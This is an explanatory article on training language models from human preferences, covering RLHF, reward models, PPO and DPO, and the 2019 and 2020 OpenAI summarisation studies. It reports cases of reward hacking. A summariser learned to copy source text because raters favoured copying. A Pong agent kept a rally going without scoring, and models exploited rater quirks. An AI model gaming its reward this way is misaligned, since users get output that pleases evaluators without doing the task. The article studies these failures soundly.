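# Adapting language models to specific tasks with human preferences, and where it falls short

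## What it means to train a model on human preferences

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and it can then translate, summarise, answer questions and write code, with varying success. Training on human preferences is one way to adapt such a model to a task. People called raters read several answers the model has written to the same request and pick the best one, a judgment called a comparison. Further training then makes answers of that kind more likely. Most users have seen the results in chatbots, but the method can also adapt a model to a single narrow task, such as summarising forum posts.

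### What a base model does

A base model is a general model that has not yet been adapted to a task. In its rawest form, it only continues text. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)" because such questions often appear in exam papers. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through preference tuning and other later training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, and stopped. The base model could supply the fact but had no particular tendency to stop there.

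Quality is a separate problem, because the training text contains both good and bad work. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should write code like the best in its training data, which may be rare. Likewise, a model should contain information about a misconception that half the population holds, without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject.

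The model gives a probability to each token, and therefore to each whole answer it might write to a prompt. Adapting the model means changing the probabilities of these answers. Researchers call the model under training, viewed as a probability distribution over answers, the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

### Three ways to adapt a model

Prompting adapts a model without changing it. The user writes instructions or puts a few worked examples before the request. This is cheap and fast, but it takes some skill. When OpenAI researchers wanted a prompted version of GPT-3 as a fair comparison for their own models, two of them each spent an hour looking for the best opening text, and they held a competition to choose between the results.

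Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model by raising the probability of good answers that people have written or collected. CSET gives the example of Brex, a business credit card company that uses fine-tuning to generate expense memos. If a firm already has thousands of good examples in its files, SFT may be all it needs. But otherwise somebody has to write the examples, the standard method can't train a model away from especially bad outputs, and a model that imitates people also imitates their errors. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that because the training objective rewards matching the example's wording, it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and it trains the model to imitate poor examples as well as good ones.

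Preference tuning starts from answers the model itself produces. The training signal applies to the whole answer and covers what to avoid as well as what to repeat.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) compared prompting, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning on requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. Raters liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, then the SFT model, and they liked the preference-tuned model best. At the largest size, they chose its answers over plain GPT-3's 85% of the time and over prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time. These results are harder to interpret as a comparison of methods, because the preference-tuned model began as the SFT model and was then trained on more human data. The experiment shows that adding preference comparisons helped, but not whether spending the same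 money on more example answers would have helped as much.

### Why people compare, and do not demonstrate or score

A service manager can usually tell which of two replies to an angry customer has the better tone. Writing the better reply is harder, and writing a formula for tone is nearly impossible. CSET compares this to a person who cannot dance but can tell a good dancer from a bad one. The quality of a summary is also hard to capture in a formula. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person, and Stiennon and colleagues cite several criticisms that it tracks human judgment poorly.

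*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person has no good way to demonstrate a backflip for a body so unlike their own, and it was unclear how to write a reward for one by hand. So the researchers watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. After 900 choices, made in under an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

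The advantage is limited because judging also gets hard as documents grow longer or the work becomes more technical. A rater who cannot check an answer may reward a wrong one that looks right.

Some projects ask raters to mark each answer out of ten, but one person's seven is another's five. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reported in a footnote that people struggled to make fine distinctions with absolute numbers. These were more researchers' impressions than measurements. Much later, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in art criticism, in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with each expert taking one category of 50 and both rating the paintings from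 1 to 5 and comparing them in pairs. On a scale where 1 means that all experts produce the same ranking, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the gap remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. It isn't known whether the gap would be the same size for other material, such as customer-service emails.

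A comparison also does not record how much better the winner was, or whether either answer was any good. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same online textbook, that a rater will choose an answer even when all of them are wrong. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to set the order of the answers and ratings to set the scale. Some evidence also favors ratings. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding an irrelevant feature to an answer changed AI judges' verdicts more often in pairwise comparison than in absolute scoring, though it did not test human raters. According to Lambert, the common practice is to train on comparisons and keep any ratings as supplementary data.

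### The loop, with customer-service replies

Suppose an online shop wants a model to draft replies to complaints. It gathers a few thousand real messages and has the model write two or more replies to each. One customer writes on Tuesday that a parcel due on Friday has not arrived, and that this is the second late delivery. Reply A apologises three times and promises a full refund, which the shop's rules do not allow. Reply B apologises once, says where the parcel is and when it should arrive, and explains how to reclaim the delivery fee.

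The shop would probably start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good past replies, so that at least some of the model's samples resemble reply B. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

The next step is to collect comparisons. A rater, perhaps an experienced service agent, reads the message and both replies and picks B. Most of the effort goes into understanding the customer's problem, so showing more replies at a time makes better use of the rater's work. Ziegler and colleagues had raters choose the best of four. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine. A full ranking gives a comparison for every pair, so four replies yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

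Training requires far more judgments than people can supply. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million answers to train a policy, but used at most 60,000 human judgments. The shop therefore trains a second model, the reward model, on the comparisons. It takes in a message and a reply and outputs a number. Training adjusts it until the replies that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. It can then score replies that no person has read.

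The policy now writes replies to customer messages, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the initial policy. This matters because the scores are reliable only for replies similar to those the raters saw. This whole procedure, which relies on a learned score, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

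The shop then has to ask people again, because a rising score shows only that the policy writes replies the reward model scores highly. Usually, raters compare the old and new models' replies to a fresh message, shown side by side in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on its model for businesses, describes such a test with 800 samples and about 65 raters, in which a tie counts as half a win. If the shop's new model wins 440 of 800 pairs, ties 80 and loses 280, its win rate is (440 + 40) / 800, or 60%.

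This check can mislead if it uses the wrong raters or compares the wrong models. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters that trained it, since a good result may only mean that the model exploits those raters' quirks. Testing only the finished model against the base model doesn't show whether the preference comparisons were worth paying for, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could account for the improvement. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares a baseline model, one with SFT alone, and one with SFT and preference tuning, with 150 blind judgments for each pairing.

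After that the loop starts again, because the policy has begun to write kinds of replies the raters have not seen. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the judgments at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Commercial systems rarely go through the pipeline only once, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

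### From simulated robots to chatbots

Learning from human rankings is older than language models, but current practice grew out of 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. On eight standard tasks with simulated robots, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, with two tasks in continuing a text in a given style and two in summarising, and Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries in 2020. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to requests of all kinds, using data from about 40 contractors, and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. ChatGPT, released late that year, made the technique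 famous. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### One task or a general assistant

InstructGPT changed both the scale of preference training and its aim, which was now to handle many kinds of request. Summaries made up only about 4% of the customer requests used to train its reward model. The rest included brainstorming, chat, rewriting and many other tasks, and raters often had to guess what a stranger had meant. Stiennon and colleagues had a far narrower target, which was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. The summary had to convey the post to someone who would read nothing else. They could write detailed instructions for this task, train the raters on them and monitor whether the raters' choices matched their own.

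Much of the best-known evidence comes from general assistants, so it does not fully apply to adapting a model to one task. A single task makes it easier to define a good response and to find raters who know the work. It may also make side effects more tolerable. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model got worse at some standard tests, including French-to-English translation, until they mixed ordinary pretraining text back into the training. A company that only wants a model to answer complaints might not mind that loss. A firm adapting a model in 2026 will also often start with one that its developer has already tuned to follow instructions, so the model already reflects the preferences of somebody else's raters.

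Preference tuning is also no longer the main part of training. *PaperGym* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the dominant approach for reasoning. In this approach, an automatic check, such as comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem, replaces the rater. *What Broke & Why* says that developers working on reasoning and on agents often skip preference tuning entirely, and that its role is to give a model "taste". For open-ended work, developers can now use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that an AI judge applies one by one, though *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes the result depend heavily on the judge. These checks could cover much of a reply to a complaint. A program can confirm the delivery date and an AI judge can check whether the reply mentions the fee, but developers would still usually ask a person whether the reply would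 calm the customer down.

The case for preference tuning on a particular task depends on whether it makes the model better at the task than prompting and SFT already do, whether the developer can trust the raters' judgments and afford enough of them, and whether those judgments capture what people want. They may not, because a rater may well prefer a soothing reply that leaves the customer without a parcel.

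## Two early summarisation projects and what their raters taught the models

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues adapted one language model to four tasks. The raters liked the results on all four, but the researchers were satisfied with only two. The other two were summarisation tasks, where the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the text because the raters chose summaries that did this. Several of the same researchers tried again the following year with raters they had trained much more carefully, and got much better summaries.

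The 2019 project started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from that year. Raters at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, made the best-of-four choices. The researchers explained each task with a few lines of instructions and 50 to 100 examples that they had judged themselves.

### Continuing a story in a given style

In the two style tasks, the model read 32 to 64 tokens of fiction and wrote up to 24 more. Raters chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a senior constable at a police counter. The untuned model continued with ordinary dialogue, such as an offer of help. After training on the happiness task, the model had the constable smile and wave them in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales".

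This took only 5,000 choices. On 1,024 new excerpts, with three raters voting on each, the raters preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. They preferred models trained on 20,000 choices to those trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time, so the extra 15,000 choices helped very little. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier evidence that language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples, which may explain why the task needed so few choices.

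To see whether they could do without raters, the researchers also trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then tuned a model to raise the classifier's score. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, which suggests that a classifier trained on product reviews is a poor guide to positive sentiment in fiction.

### Summaries that copy

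One summarisation task used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The other, known as TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. The main models each learned from 60,000 choices made by raters. Raters preferred these models' summaries to those of a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 80% on news, and to human-written summaries 96% and 84% of the time, respectively.

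That last result worried Ziegler and colleagues, and they looked at what the model was writing. OpenAI's post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the source text. The researchers also read 30 summaries per model from each dataset and counted how many contained only statements that the source supported.

| Summaries from | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
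|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after preference tuning | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after SFT | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after SFT, then preference tuning | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| People | 96.7% | 98.9% | not counted | not counted |

The preference-tuned model was accurate because it copied nearly all of its text from the article. Given an article about a solar-powered plane held up by bad weather in China, it reproduced the reporter's sentence about an overnight stop that had lasted two and a half weeks. The models that paraphrased made errors, such as swapping names or merging several sentences into a claim that the article did not make.

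The raters were asked to choose useful summaries that stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own, and to count any information that was not in the source against a summary. The instructions for news also ruled out quotations that were not word for word. Neither set of instructions mentioned copying. The untuned model copied about 8% of its sentences on news and 4% on Reddit. Its copied summaries were true, while most of its others contained something false, so a rater who followed the instructions would often pick the copied summary. Training made such summaries more likely, the raters kept choosing them, and copying rose to 97.5% of sentences on news and 71% on Reddit.

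This doesn't explain why the raters rejected the human-written summaries. The researchers also read those summaries, and thought them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Yet the raters preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied unchanged, to the human summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. They also slightly preferred those three sentences to the tuned model's summaries. OpenAI attributed these preferences to a shortcut. Raters want to work fast, and checking whether a summary's sentences appear in the post is much quicker than understanding the post and judging whether the summary represents it well. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of the raters' choices and did not watch them work.

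The model copied selectively. On Reddit, it began its summary with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The untuned model also skipped greetings, so the tuned model probably did not learn this from the raters.

ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, ranked the models differently from the raters. It placed the preference-tuned model below the SFT model on both datasets, and the model trained in both stages above them. This top-ranked model made unsupported claims in 19 of 30 Reddit summaries, so ROUGE would not have been a safe replacement for the raters.

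### Noise, or a different standard

The researchers measured their own agreement on 100 questions from each of two tasks. When two of them independently picked the best of four answers, they chose the same one 62% of the time on the happiness task and 61% on Reddit summaries, compared with 25% for random guessing. They often disagreed even though they had designed the tasks and wanted to do them well. One summary might omit a key point while another got a detail wrong, and the instructions gave no rule for deciding which was worse.

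Agreement with the raters was lower, though the paper gives two versions of the figures. The main text says that the authors agreed with raters 38% of the time on happiness and 46% on Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix gives those figures for agreement between raters, and lists agreement between an author and a rater as 44% on happiness and 38% on Reddit summaries. The table is probably right, since it lists every pairing with its margin of error. If so, the raters agreed with each other about Reddit summaries more than they agreed with the researchers. This would suggest that they shared a standard of their own rather than clicking at random, but the evidence is thin because the 38% has a margin of error of five points either way.

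Collecting more judgments can average out raters' random errors, but it won't remove a standard that most raters share, and the model will learn that standard.

### Online, offline and batched collection

The first attempts at quality control ran into a problem of timing. Ziegler and colleagues tried two ways of scheduling the human work. In offline collection, raters judge only answers from the untuned model, and training starts when they have finished. In online collection, they keep judging throughout training, and see whatever the policy is currently writing. The online system paused training whenever the raters fell behind schedule. If training begins with N₀ judgments and is to end with N, then after a fraction t of the training it needs

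N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − t)²).

Most of the judging came early. With 10,000 judgments at the start and 60,000 in total, for instance, raters would have to provide 47,500 by the halfway point. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the process.

Online collection made no difference for the style tasks, but it seemed to help with summaries. The paper's introduction reports that raters preferred the online model 71% of the time on Reddit posts, though its results table gives 64%. On news, the figure was 65%. The offline model's summaries were also often inaccurate. But the comparisons between models were noisy. In 60% of cases, raters preferred the Reddit model trained on 30,000 judgments to the one trained on 60,000, which is hard to explain except by luck in training. Repeating each run with fresh human judgments would have cost too much, so some of the online model's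 advantage could also be luck.

Online collection also made bad judging harder to catch. Scale AI had about half an hour to return each answer. To check its freelancers, it hid test questions among the real ones, using questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and it removed people who did poorly. The test questions all used summaries from the untuned model. As the policy changed, the real questions looked less like the tests, so passing them was weaker evidence that a rater handled the real questions well. By the time the company identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices might already have trained the reward model. Bad judging was even harder to catch in an earlier version, in which raters gave marks from 1 to 10. Most marks were 7s and 8s, so a rater could get past the filter with a simple strategy.

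In one training run, the raters could see a problem but could do little about it. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the answers raters liked least. Usually this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the text still read as natural language. The raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after the run had ended. They later suggested giving raters something like the cord in a Toyota factory that lets any worker stop the line.

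Their remedy for the scheduling problem was to collect judgments in batches. Raters judge a large set of answers from the current policy, with time for proper checks. The reward model then stays frozen while the policy trains, and the new policy supplies the answers for the next batch. Raters still see the model's newer behaviour, though less often. If something breaks, the researchers can examine one part at a time.

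### The second attempt

Stiennon and colleagues adopted this schedule in 2020. They trained only on Reddit posts, because copying already does well on news. Raters compared two summaries at a time instead of four. The largest policy had 6.7 billion parameters, and every policy started from an SFT model, whereas the main 2019 models had started from plain GPT-2. Raters made about 65,000 judgments, nearly the same number as in 2019.

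The biggest practical change was in how the researchers treated the raters. Besides training the raters and monitoring their choices, the researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The 2020 figures can't be compared directly with those of 2019, because people agree by chance more often when choosing between two summaries than among four. A rough common scale is the share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that each pair covered. For a researcher and a rater judging Reddit summaries in 2019, this is (38 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 17%, and it would still be only 28% if the paper's main text were right and its table wrong. In 2020 it is (77 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 54%. For two researchers it went from 48% to 46%. The correction is crude,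 since the two projects asked about different summaries. Still, the researchers found the task about as hard as before, while the raters went from agreeing with researchers much less than researchers agreed with each other to agreeing with them roughly as much. That is good evidence that the training taught the raters to apply the researchers' standard.

The summaries were also much better. Raters preferred those from a preference-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model about ten times that size. The larger preference-tuned model did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries, but raters still preferred it to the human versions about 65% of the time after a correction for length. It had received no human feedback on news articles, yet OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports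 that at equal length raters scored its news summaries above the human-written ones.

Oddly, the 2019 model had the higher win rate. Its raters preferred its summaries to the human ones 96% of the time on the same kind of Reddit post, but a win rate means little unless we know what the raters were rewarding.

### How much of the improvement came from the raters

The second project changed so many things at once that careful raters alone can't be credited with the shift from a model that copied to one that summarised.

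Model size is probably the least important of the rival explanations. The smaller 2020 policy was less than twice the size of the 2019 one, and a supervised model ten times the size of that 2020 policy still fell short of the human summaries. Size did help, though. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the comparison data raised it by about 1.1.

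The starting point matters more, at least for copying. In 2019 the researchers also used the same pool of raters to tune a model that had first gone through SFT. It copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news, compared with 71% and about 98% for the model that skipped SFT. So most of the drop in copying did not require better raters. But the summaries also became less accurate, and the 2019 raters preferred the model that skipped SFT in 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts. With those raters, further training might well have pushed the model back towards copying. In 2020 the tuned models overlapped less with the source than the base models did.

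The clearest evidence about the raters comes from summaries made by copying the opening sentences of a Reddit post, since these don't depend on the model. In 2019 raters preferred them to the human summary almost every time, but Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying of this kind did poorly with their raters on Reddit posts. The standard of judgment had changed in some way, although Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the Reddit data for quality, so their human summaries may have been better.

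On news, the trained raters still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human summary. This time the researchers examined the cases where the preference was strongest, and came to agree with the raters. The human summaries in that dataset are highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. Many of them left out a main point of the article or included facts that were not in it, so a rater who had only the article would reasonably mark them down. Some of what looked like laziness in 2019 was therefore probably sound judgment about bad reference summaries, and the evidence against the earlier raters comes mostly from the Reddit posts.

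Nobody isolated the effect of the batches. A reviewer of the conference version, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), asked whether the claim that the new way of collecting judgments was better than the online one had been tested, and the paper does not compare the two directly. The effect of the batches would be hard to separate from that of the raters anyway, because the extra time made closer supervision possible. The paper also does not compare collecting judgments with spending the same money on example summaries. Stiennon and colleagues say that the judgments took thousands of hours of raters' time, and that they could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality example summaries as well.

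Another reviewer wanted the 2019 system included as a baseline. Having the 2020 raters judge its summaries would have shown how much the standard of judgment had changed, and training the 2020 model on the 2019 judgments would have shown how much that change improved the summaries.

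## How comparisons change a model: reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO

The raters in both summarisation projects only chose between summaries. To train on their choices, the researchers needed a rule relating a choice between two answers to a score for each. Most preference tuning uses the Bradley–Terry model for this, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from rearranging the equations that follow from it.

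### From choices to scores

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives every answer a single number, its reward. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The function σ is the logistic function, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%.

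*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, gives one derivation of this formula. Suppose a rater perceives each answer's reward plus some random error, and picks the answer that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the logistic function gives the exact probability of each choice. Researchers used the same model to study how travellers choose between forms of transport long before anyone applied it to chatbots.

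Only the differences between rewards matter, so rewards of 0, 1 and 2 predict the same choices as rewards of 100, 101 and 102. A reward means nothing by itself, and developers usually shift the rewards so that they average zero.

The reward model is often a copy of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model with one extra layer that turns its internal state into a number. For each comparison, training tries to reduce this loss, in which log is the natural logarithm:

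loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

In the late parcel example, the rater chose reply B over reply A. If the reward model scores the replies equally, the loss is 0.693. The loss falls to 0.313 if B scores 1 higher than A, and rises to 1.313 if B scores 1 lower. Each training step raises B's score and lowers A's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to A being preferred. That probability is 27% when B leads by 1 and 73% when B trails by 1. Training therefore changes the scores most on comparisons where the model's ranking differs from the rater's, even when the rater made a mistake.

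### Raising the score without drifting too far

The policy should now write answers that score highly, but stay near the reference model. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / ref(y)) over the answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

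This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z.

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
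|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

With β = 1, the products are 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. They add up to 1.98, and dividing each by that total gives the fourth column. Halving β squares the factors, which moves most of the probability to C.

With β = 1, a policy that always writes C, which has the highest reward, scores worse than the untuned model. Its reward is 2, but the penalty for drift is log 10 = 2.30, so its total is −0.30. The untuned model has a reward of 0.40 and no penalty, for a total of 0.40. The policy in the table scores 0.68.

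No other policy can beat it, because every answer has the same reward once the penalty for changing its probability is included. C has a reward of 2, but its probability has grown 3.73-fold, so a penalty of log 3.73 = 1.32 leaves 0.68. A has a reward of 0, but its probability has roughly halved, which adds 0.68. B also comes to 0.68. Moving probability from one answer to another therefore gains nothing.

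Repeating the procedure weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model. If a team takes the β = 1 policy as its new reference model and trains again with the same rewards, it gets the β = 0.5 column. Each round can seem to make only a small change, while the policy keeps moving away from the original model and towards answers on which the reward model may be wrong.

### What PPO does

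Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²⁵⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens. Developers instead approach the best policy by sampling, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

The policy first writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts β × log(π(y) / ref(y)) to penalize drift from the reference model. Another network, the critic, estimates partway through an answer how much reward the whole answer is likely to receive. From these estimates the program calculates an advantage for each token, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic's estimate. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers.

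PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion since the policy generated the answer, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. If the limit is 20%, raising a favoured token's probability from 0.30 improves the objective only up to 0.36. Unlike the KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference model, this limit compares it with the recent version that generated the answer.

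The procedure is slow and takes a lot of memory because it involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, with automatic checks of the answers instead of a reward model. Zeng and colleagues relay an argument that PPO's limits on updates are unnecessary for language models, where the random variation they guard against is fairly small.

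### Solving for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the best policy and ran it backwards. It normally turns rewards into probabilities, but anyone who has the best policy can also work out the rewards that produced it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / ref(y)) + β × log Z.

In the three-answer example, C's reward of 2 is 1.32 + 0.68. The trouble is still Z, which nobody can calculate. But Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

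r(winner) − r(loser) = β × [log(π(winner) / ref(winner)) − log(π(loser) / ref(loser))].

The last step is to put this difference into the reward model's loss, and adjust the policy itself to reduce it:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(winner) / ref(winner)) − log(π(loser) / ref(loser))]).

This expression is easy to compute because a language model can give the probability of any particular answer. DPO needs no separate reward model, no critic and no sampling during training. It trains on a file of comparisons much as supervised fine-tuning trains on a file of examples.

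With β = 0.1, the loss on one pair starts at 0.693, because the policy and the reference model are identical and both log-ratios are zero. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 2, the preferred answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a seventh as likely. The gap between the log-ratios is now 4, and β × 4 = 0.4. Since σ(0.4) = 0.599, the loss falls to 0.513.

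That is a small fall for such a large change in the model. The policy's probabilities now imply that a rater would choose the preferred answer only 60% of the time. The gap would have to reach 10 to imply 73%. With β = 1, a gap of 4 would already imply 98%, and the pair would have almost no further influence on training. A small β therefore lets DPO move the policy far from the reference model.

DPO also weights each pair by how wrong the policy's implied ranking is. The weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.40 once the gap reaches 4. Rafailov and colleagues found that raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the rejected one's without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

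### How the preferred answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability. In the worked example, the preferred answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected answer's fell by 2. If they had fallen by 2 and 6 instead, the gap would still be 4 and the loss still 0.513, even though the preferred answer would be only about a seventh as likely as before.

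Training can make the preferred reply less likely when it has a lot in common with the rejected one. Two replies to the same complaint may share a greeting, an apology and half their wording. A training step that makes the rejected reply less likely also affects the shared wording, which can make the preferred reply less likely too. The loss keeps falling as long as the rejected reply's probability drops faster.

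The lost probability has to go to answers that no rater compared. Zeng and colleagues repeat a small example from an earlier study. The reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero, and in the only comparison, the rater prefers the first to the second. DPO reaches its lowest possible loss by giving the second answer no probability, however it divides the rest between the first and the third. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty can't give the third answer any probability, because it multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor, and the third answer's is zero.

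The loss permits the outcome in this example, but the usual results of training may be better. Real language models give almost every string of words some probability, and DPO starts from the reference model and normally stops long before the loss reaches a minimum. Still, a falling loss doesn't show that the model has become more likely to write the answers people preferred. A developer can check this by tracking the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers separately.

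### Variants of DPO

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups DPO and its many successors as direct alignment algorithms. Most of the successors change the loss to address a particular weakness.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is for preferences that look certain. If raters always choose A over B, the Bradley–Terry model can only fit that with an infinite difference in reward. No value of β can restrain an infinite reward, so the best policy never writes B. This is a common situation, because many datasets contain a single judgment for each pair, and one vote out of one is unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that DPO still assumes that scores for single answers can stand in for comparisons. (Such scores also can't represent a group of raters in which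 majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.) IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

IPO loss = (β × gap − ½)².

With β = 0.1, the IPO loss is smallest when the gap is 5. The worked pair, with its gap of 4, has a loss of 0.01. If the gap grows to 10, the loss returns to its starting value of 0.25, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an experiment on an artificial choice problem in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it.

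Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses feedback on single answers, such as a customer's thumbs down on a reply, so it doesn't need paired comparisons. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) borrows from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky held that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. The method calculates log(π(y) / ref(y)) for one answer and compares it with the policy's average drift from the reference model. The loss falls as this value rises above the average for an answer marked good, or drops below it for an answer marked bad. The effect levels off at both ends, so no single label can keep changing the policy indefinitely. Developers can also give good and bad labels different weights, which helps when they have far more of one kind.

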